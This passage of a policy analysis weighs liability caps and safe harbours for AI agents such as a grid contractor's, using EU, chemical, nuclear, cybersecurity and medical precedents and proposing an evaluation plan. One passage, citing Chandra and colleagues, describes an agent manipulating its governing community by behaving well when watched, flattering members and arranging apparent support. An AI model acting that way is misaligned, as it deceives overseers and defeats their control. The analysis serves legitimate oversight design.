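Another approach is to change what the certifier earns. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, used game theory to study private regulators that must choose between good and poor inspection. AI companies see which kind of regulator they face before deciding how much care to take. Good inspection costs more than it earns, so regulators choose poor inspection unless the government intervenes.

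Paying every regulator the same fee doesn't help, because careless regulators collect it too. Paying a bounty for each unsafe company caught can also fail, because companies that face a good regulator behave safely, so the regulator catches nobody and earns nothing. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend paying each regulator unless the government finds that the regulator missed unsafe behaviour it should have detected.

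Suppose good inspection costs a certifier an extra $1 million a year, and the government pays it $3 million a year unless it discovers a failure. A careful certifier keeps $2 million. A careless one expects to keep more unless the chance of discovery is at least one in three. If the government relies on serious accidents to reveal failures, that chance is only about one in six for a certifier with 20 clients like the contractor. To remove the advantage of carelessness, the government would have to inspect some of the clients itself or double the payment.

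Bova and colleagues similarly conclude that the government needs to monitor the market closely. Their model also assumes that the government can force every company to hire a regulator, whereas Ball's scheme is voluntary. They warn that a scheme strong enough to deter dangerous behaviour may slow companies down unnecessarily when the actual risk is low.

### Europe's code of practice

The European Union combines a voluntary code with a compulsory law. Thirteen independent experts wrote the code of practice for general-purpose AI, with comments from about 1,000 participants, including AI companies, academics and campaign groups. The European Commission published the code in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

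Signing the code gives a company a recognised way to show that it has met its duties under the AI Act, which are the same whether or not it signs. The Commission promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, and said it would focus on whether they follow the code. It may also take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. A company that doesn't sign has to show that its own methods are adequate and can expect more requests for information.

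About two dozen companies had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI by August 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two leading Chinese developers, weren't among the first signatories either.

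The Act's duties for these models began in August 2025, but for the first year the Commission had no power to fine their providers. It offered to help signatories of the code, and promised not to treat them as having broken it if they hadn't carried out every commitment immediately. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test models itself and order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

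The code supports part of the argument for a safe harbour, because companies accepted detailed conditions in return for easier treatment under a law they couldn't avoid. That treatment became more valuable when fines began, but most of the companies had signed a year earlier and may have been preparing for the fines or protecting their reputations. The code also required much less of them than a compute licence would, since no outsider could vote on whether a model ran and no company had to post a bond.

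### Promises made without liability relief

American companies have recently accepted outside scrutiny without any legal benefit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to letting outside evaluators work inside it. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

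On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). The companies agreed to strengthen their internal controls, hire an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for oversight. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

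These promises weaken the claim that companies will accept oversight only in return for a liability shield. Companies may still have acted partly out of fear of something worse. The senators called for civil and criminal liability only a day after the ceremony, and companies could see that pressure for new laws was growing. Companies also gave up less by making these promises than they would by joining a compute regime. A company that ignored the accord might embarrass itself, but it wouldn't forfeit a bond or lose a licence. An embedded evaluator could learn a great deal about a company's safety work without any power to halt its agents.

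### What happened in chemicals and nuclear power

The American chemical industry tried a code without effective penalties after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The industry's main trade association launched its Responsible Care programme in 1988 and made participation a condition of membership. Companies promised to adopt more than 100 management practices for things such as pollution and emergency planning. For years, they assessed their own progress, and no outside body had to check it.

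King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied about 3,600 plants owned by some 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. About 130 of the companies took part in the programme. They compared plants of similar size in the same line of business, using the plants' reported toxic emissions, adjusted for how harmful each chemical was. Members tended to be dirtier than non-members, and they reduced their relative emissions more slowly after joining. King and Lenox concluded that poor performers could use membership to improve their reputations because the association did not punish them for breaking their promises.

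*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) later found a similar problem, estimating that participation raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. However, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), by the same two economists, estimated that participation reduced the likelihood of an accident by about 69%. The difference may be because an explosion is harder to hide than a gradual release of pollution and can destroy the company's own plant.

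The accident result matters more for the grid contractor, whose failures would also be sudden and visible. But it is an estimate based on companies that chose to join, and careful companies may differ from others in ways the data don't capture. The chemical association later required members to obtain independent certification, so it evidently no longer considered self-assessment enough.

The nuclear operators' institute, described in Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), was a stronger system of mutual inspection. The title refers to the operators' belief that another serious accident at any American reactor could end public support for all of them. Every utility with a reactor joined the institute. Teams that included staff from other plants inspected and rated each site. The institute's leaders discussed the results at a private meeting of the companies' chief executives, so the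 head of a badly run plant had to face his peers.

The industry's record improved considerably. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to about one a year in the early 1990s. The government tightened its own rules in the same period, so the institute can't take all the credit.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much the institute relied on the regulator. The institute's inspectors had criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. The institute then told the utility's board that the company's recovery plans were inadequate, and the utility's top executives soon left. Rees argues that peer pressure worked partly because a powerful regulator backed it.

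AI companies share some of the nuclear industry's fear that one company's disaster would bring restrictions on all of them, but they compete much more directly than nuclear utilities do. A utility could show its methods to another utility hundreds of miles away without losing customers, whereas an AI company that let a rival's engineers inspect it might reveal its most valuable work. An industry body for AI would probably need independent inspectors, and a regulator or insurer willing to act on their findings.

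### Communities that govern their own agents

A community can adopt the regime because its members want control over an agent they already use. Several universities might share an AI agent that plans experiments and allocates time on their computing cluster. The universities would write the rules, vote on when the agent could run and appoint whoever held the signing key. A laboratory that disliked the result could leave. A city can adopt the same rules for an agent that manages its power grid, but a resident who loses the vote can't easily move to another grid.

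A cooperative's members own its bond, so when the bond compensates a member harmed by the cooperative's agent, that member and the others share the cost, as in a kind of mutual insurance. But the liability cap also limits claims by outsiders, who neither voted for the agent nor agreed to limit their claims. If an electricity cooperative's agent blacked out a neighbouring town, the cap would save the members money at the town's expense. A fair version would apply the cap only to members' claims.

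Low turnout is another risk. Chandra and colleagues warn that a small or unrepresentative group of voters weakens the results of their model. A quorum can stop a few supporters from starting the agent, but it doesn't show that the people who didn't vote agree.

Chandra and colleagues consider the deepest problem to be that the agent may influence the people who govern it. It could behave well while members are watching, flatter them or arrange what looks like public support. The voting formula magnifies small changes of opinion. If 20 members each contribute one unit in support and 18 each contribute one against, the scores are 400 and 324, a lead of 76. If the agent persuades two objectors to change sides, the scores become 484 and 256, and the lead triples to 228.

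Chandra and colleagues propose making the bond depend on a finding of harm rather than on the agent's popularity, and having different people operate the agent and govern it. They acknowledge that these partial defences don't solve the problem. The same problem could arise under a mandate that relied on a residents' vote, but a community without an outside regulator has fewer ways to notice it.

Chandra and colleagues make too strong a general claim when they write that, if liability outside the regime is weak, "only the commons route remains", by which they mean adoption by a community. A mandate can rely on fines, and a laboratory can use the model as an internal checkpoint without the threat of a lawsuit. A city that hires only members can give contractors a reason to join even if nobody could successfully sue them. The European code attracted most of the leading Western developers without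 limiting what they might owe to victims.

The claim is more convincing for a company that can refuse to join, has no customer or regulator insisting on membership, and would have to let outsiders stop its agent. Neither the White House accord nor the promises about evaluators required companies to give outsiders that power. If liability were weak and legislators were unwilling to impose a mandate, such a regime might consist almost entirely of volunteer communities. They would probably have supervised their agents fairly carefully anyway, so the regime could have many members and still prevent few accidents.

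## Checking whether a safe harbour works

The number of members can't show whether a regime prevents accidents. A safe harbour can get more companies to join, make companies more careful, and reduce the harm people suffer, but none of these effects guarantees the next. The grid contractor might join and change nothing because its staff already approved every disconnection. Or it might start checking its building records every week, but residents would be hardly any safer if most wrongful disconnections came from faulty meter data. Most of the evidence from other industries is about who joined.

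### Why members may look safer than they are

Suppose 100 contractors run grid agents. Forty are careful and have a 1% chance of a serious accident each year. The other 60 are careless and have a 3% chance. A new regime sets conditions that the careful contractors already meet, so 30 careful contractors and 10 careless ones join, and nobody changes how they work. Members then have an average risk of 1.5%, compared with about 2.7% for non-members. In a raw comparison, the regime would appear to have reduced accidents by 44%, even though it had prevented none.

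Selection bias can also make a safe harbour look less effective than it is. A contractor with a dangerous agent has more to gain from a liability cap, and King and Lenox found that chemical companies in Responsible Care tended to be dirtier than those outside it. A regime that attracted such companies could make them safer, and they could still have a worse record than companies that didn't join.

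Comparing members before and after they join removes some of this bias, but it also counts improvements that would have happened without the regime. If each member's wrongful disconnections fell from 30 a year to 18, while those of similar non-members fell from 33 to 24, better models probably explain most of the change. Only about 3 of the 12 fewer disconnections per member could be attributed to the regime.

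The effect of a liability cap is also hard to isolate when the cap comes with other rules. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans et al., 2025) takes the Price-Anderson Act as a sign that liability caps can encourage companies to adopt rigorous safety standards voluntarily. But American reactor owners also need a federal licence with its own safety requirements, so we can't tell from their conduct what the cap added.

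### Cybersecurity standards in Ohio and other states

Ohio's Data Protection Act took effect in November 2018. It gives a business an affirmative defence to certain data breach lawsuits if its cybersecurity programme meets an industry-recognised standard, according to Jones Day (2018). The business must prove that it meets all the requirements (Blank Rome, *Ohio's Data Protection Act*). Utah and Connecticut passed related laws in 2021, Iowa in 2023 and Texas in 2025. The Connecticut and Texas laws protect companies only from punitive damages, and the Texas law covers only businesses with fewer than 250 employees.

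There appears to be no published evaluation of the Ohio law. Nobody can count its participants, because a company raises the defence after someone sues, without registering for it beforehand. A business that improved its security because of the law therefore looks the same as one that would have done so anyway.

Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *New Ohio Law Leaves Residents Unprotected* objects that the law lets companies avoid compensating breach victims. Supporters expect the law to make breaches rarer. Researchers could test both views by comparing states whose laws took effect at different times, but they would need to know which companies had adopted a standard and which legal claims the defence had blocked. Many Ohio companies also have customers who can sue them in other states, so the law changes only part of their exposure to lawsuits.

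A compute regime could borrow the burden of proof and the use of an outside standard from Ohio's law. The regime would be easier to evaluate than that law because the regulator would know who held a licence and when the licence began. But Ohio businesses don't give anyone the power to switch off their products, so even a favourable evaluation of Ohio's law would not show that the contractor would accept a residents' vote.

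### Sharing information about cyber threats

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share signs of a cyberattack with each other or the federal government. In 2016 the government set up a free service for exchanging this information automatically. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS OIG) tracked its use in *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025):

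| Year | Participants | Threat indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The act's liability protection was in force throughout, so it can't explain why participation rose and then fell by almost two-thirds. According to The Record, an earlier audit partly blamed the agency running the service, which had no strategy for recruiting and keeping participants. Companies can share information in other ways, so the fall in participation doesn't prove that they shared less overall.

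The amount of information shared is no better as a measure. It fell sharply in 2022 because one federal participant, which had shared about 9 million items, stopped taking part. It recovered in 2024 mainly because a single company supplied 89% of the items in the collection open to all participants. DHS OIG (2022) reports that the agency made limited progress on the quality of the information in 2019 and 2020, while participation was still growing.

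Participants' opinions are just as hard to interpret. DHS OIG asked 135 of them for feedback on the service and heard from 10, all private organisations. The non-federal participants it interviewed found the service useful, but organisations that valued it were probably more likely to reply.

None of these reviews measured whether attacks became rarer or less damaging. *Cybersecurity* (2025), by GAO, Congress's audit office, concludes that the act contributed to information sharing. IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) covers agencies' procedures, their handling of classified and personal information, and barriers to sharing, because Congress told inspectors general to assess those subjects. If legislators want to know whether a compute regime reduces harm, the statute should require reviewers to assess that.

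The act lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress restored it temporarily on 12 November, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). It is hard to tell from those six weeks how much the protection mattered, because the federal government was shut down at the same time and any drop in sharing could have had another cause. Companies may also have expected Congress to cover the gap later, which it did in February 2026, as *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* explains.

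The best available account of the effect is one practitioner's impression. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose member companies share threat information. He told Roll Call in October 2026 that he had not seen "too much change" without a long-term renewal, but that the uncertainty had possibly discouraged new organisations from starting to share information. This suggests that an evaluation of a lapse should look at new members separately from existing ones, which have already paid to set up their systems.

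The contractor faces a different decision from a company sharing threat information, which joins a free service and seeks protection for the sharing itself. But one large member could distort a compute regime's statistics in the same way. If one company used 80% of the licensed computing, the total would mostly rise and fall with that company's business.

### Anti-terrorism technology

The SAFETY Act of 2002 resembles a compute licence more closely, because outside experts assess a particular product or service before its seller gets protection. Designation by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) caps the seller's liability for claims arising from a terrorist attack and rules out punitive damages. Certification adds a rebuttable presumption that the seller can use a defence available to government contractors.

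The Institute for Defense Analyses reviews applications for the department. *Countering Terrorism One Technology at a Time*, by the institute's Laura Itle, reports that the institute had assessed several thousand applications, which led to 934 designations and certifications in 14 years. The total later passed 1,000, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS OKs 1,000th Anti-Terrorism Product Under SAFETY Act*. These figures show that companies wanted the protection and that reviewers could process the applications, but not whether the approved products prevented any attack. They also don't give a refusal rate, because some applicants may have withdrawn or reapplied.

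One of the act's criteria is whether a product would probably go unused, or be used too little, without the protection. A compute regulator could similarly ask applicants for evidence that they would not join without the liability cap. Applicants have a reason to say they need the cap, so the regulator should check how many of those it refuses accept the same conditions under ordinary liability. If most do, the cap is unnecessary.

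Companies have hardly ever relied on the act in court. In October 2017 a gunman in a Las Vegas hotel owned by MGM Resorts killed 58 people at a music festival. MGM asked federal courts to declare it immune from claims by hundreds of victims, on the grounds that DHS had certified the festival's security company. DHS had not designated the shooting a terrorist attack, and the lawyer Brian Finch told the ABA Journal that the certification didn't cover MGM's own security. MGM agreed in 2019 to pay up to $800 million and later dropped its cases, so no court ruled on either point. Lawyers who followed the litigation for JD Supra knew of no other case in which a company had used a certification as a defence.

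Some of the act's administrative rules would suit a compute regime. According to DHS, protection typically expires after five years unless the seller renews it. DHS can end it early if the seller fails to certify that it has the required insurance, or makes a significant change to the technology without telling the department. A compute regime could similarly require a contractor to report retraining its model.

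The act's trigger transfers less well to a grid agent. The act applies only to terrorist attacks, and the Secretary of Homeland Security has discretion to decide what counts as one (DHS 2016). A grid agent can cause an accident at any time without a terrorist being involved. Its safe harbour would probably face more claims, and the additional accidents would harm more people but also give evaluators more cases to study.

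### Medical guidelines

Malpractice claims are common enough for researchers to study in large numbers. *Greatest impact of safe harbor rule may be to improve patient safety* (Allen Kachalia and colleagues, 2014) examines claims closed in Oregon between 2002 and 2009 and estimates how each would have ended if the law had protected doctors who followed designated guidelines. Oregon had no such law, so the study is a simulation based on real cases.

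A safe harbour would have changed the outcome in the doctor's favour in only 1% of claims, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Medical Malpractice Safe Harbor*. Healthcare Dive puts it at three of 970 claims, or about 0.3%. Both figures are very small, and both could be right if the researchers examined only some of the 970 claims in detail.

The contractor's safe harbour could have a similarly small effect if it protected only careful conduct. Suppose its conditions addressed the cause of 30% of accidents, the contractor had met them in half of those cases, and without protection it would have lost a tenth of the lawsuits that followed. The safe harbour would then change the legal outcome for only 1.5% of accidents. A cap that applied even when the contractor was careless would affect many more cases.

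Kachalia and colleagues thought the larger benefit might be safer treatment, because protection could encourage more doctors to follow guidelines. Old claims can't show whether doctors would do so. EMRA, an association of trainee emergency doctors, cites an Oregon pilot study that projected a fall of more than 5% in liability costs, but that is also a forecast.

A medical article reposted by the blog timallenmdjd (2017) reports that safe harbours based on medical guidelines had no apparent impact in the states that tried them, and that the programmes dwindled.

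There is better evidence that legal standards can change doctors' conduct. Some states began judging doctors by national practice instead of local custom. Differences between these states and the rest of the country in certain medical practices then shrank by 30% to 50%, according to the Center for American Progress, which supports safe harbours. But the new standard applied to every doctor in the state, so this is weak evidence of how companies would respond to a scheme they can decline. The smaller differences also don't necessarily mean that treatment improved.

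The main lesson for a compute regime is that its safe harbour conditions must cover the mistakes that cause accidents. Those mistakes are harder to cover for grid agents than in medicine, which has detailed guidelines and decades of legal claims to draw on.

### An evaluation plan

A regulator would need to start collecting data at least a year before the first licence. Once the contractor has joined, nobody can reliably reconstruct how it behaved beforehand or what it expected to pay outside the regime. The plan needs separate measures for each outcome, and for compensation:

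| Question | What to record | Where to get it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the cap persuade companies to join? | Assets, insurance premiums, policy exclusions and past claims | Applicants and their insurers |
| Did they take more care? | How often they check building records, who approves disconnections, how quickly they fix known faults | Auditors |
| Did harm fall? | Wrongful disconnections, hours without power, injuries and property losses | Utilities, hospitals and insurers |
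| Did victims recover their losses? | Proven losses, settlements, bond payments and claims the cap blocked | Courts, members and victims |

The regulator needs the same data from non-members, which have no reason to volunteer it. Legislators could require every company that runs a grid agent, licensed or not, to report wrongful disconnections. Evaluators could then match each member with a non-member of similar size that runs a similar agent on a similar grid, and compare how their records changed.

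A lottery would give a more reliable answer. If 60 contractors applied for 30 places in the first year, the regulator could draw the 30 at random and admit the rest a year later. Both groups would have applied, so a difference between them would be less likely to reflect the kind of company that applies. The lottery would test the whole regime, including the vote and the computing budget. To learn what the cap itself contributes, the regulator could offer a cap in some cities and a computing subsidy in others.

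Serious accidents are too rare to show whether the regime works. Suppose 100 members each have a 1% annual chance of an accident, and 100 comparable non-members each have a 2% chance. Over five years, evaluators would expect 5 accidents among members and 10 among non-members. Even though the regime had halved the risk, there would be about a one-in-eight chance that members had at least as many accidents as non-members. Brief wrongful disconnections are more frequent and would give evaluators more data. At about 30 per company per year, 20 members and 20 non-members would have more than 1,000 in a single year.

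Counting small incidents can also mislead, because a contractor with good logs will find more of its own mistakes, so members could appear to get worse when they join. The utility's outage records avoid this problem because they don't depend on what the contractor reports. Evaluators should also count incidents across the whole company, or a member could improve its record by moving its riskiest agent to unlicensed chips.

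The regulator should publish every claim in which a member invokes the protection, along with how much the victim lost and how much they received. Members would also have to report private settlements, because a contractor that pays victims to drop their claims keeps those accidents out of the formal findings.

The regulator also needs a record of every application, refusal, withdrawal and lost certificate, with reasons. The record should list residents' refusals separately, because residents might refuse a safe agent or like one that a certifier rejects as unsafe. To test the certifiers, the regulator could send them applications with deliberate faults, such as building records that omit a clinic, and count how many faults they notice.

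Finally, the statute should set a date for the protection to end unless legislators renew it. Five years would match the usual length of a SAFETY Act approval, and an independent evaluation due a year before expiry would give legislators time to act. Without that time, they may resort to a series of short extensions, as Congress has with the 2015 cybersecurity act. The latest extension runs to 11 December 2026, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House version of the annual defence bill includes a ten-year renewal. The statute should also copy the 2015 act's rule that actions taken under the law before it expires keep their protection, so that a contractor could rely on its licence without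 guessing how legislators would vote.

Legislators should write the conditions for withdrawal before they know the results. They might end the cap for new licences if members' wrongful disconnections had not fallen at least 20% further than those of similar non-members, or if victims recovered less than an agreed share of their losses. An inconclusive result is quite likely, so legislators also need to specify what happens then. Ending the cap seems the better default, because the cap takes money from victims after every large accident and only a real gain in safety would justify that. The regulator could keep the licences and replace the cap with a subsidy.

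### Warning signs

The regime may be failing if it has many members whose conduct hasn't changed. Auditors might find that 45 of 50 members already met every condition before they joined. The cap would then reduce the liability of companies that were already careful, and their victims would bear the losses above it. But those companies may have improved in the year before launch in order to qualify, which is another reason to collect data early.

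An absence of refusals is harder to interpret. Weak applicants may have stayed away because the conditions were strict, or the certifiers may have approved everyone. The deliberately faulty applications would help evaluators distinguish between these explanations. If residents never refuse an agent either, evaluators should check how many people voted and whether the regulator lowered the quorum or the start margin to attract members.

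A liability cap leaves part of every large loss uncompensated, so unpaid victims may be a sign that the regime is working as designed. Legislators therefore need to decide in advance how large a shortfall they will accept. Court records will understate the shortfall, because a clinic whose lawyer explains the cap may never sue. Evaluators would have to start from the utility's list of disconnected buildings and ask the people in them what they lost and who paid.
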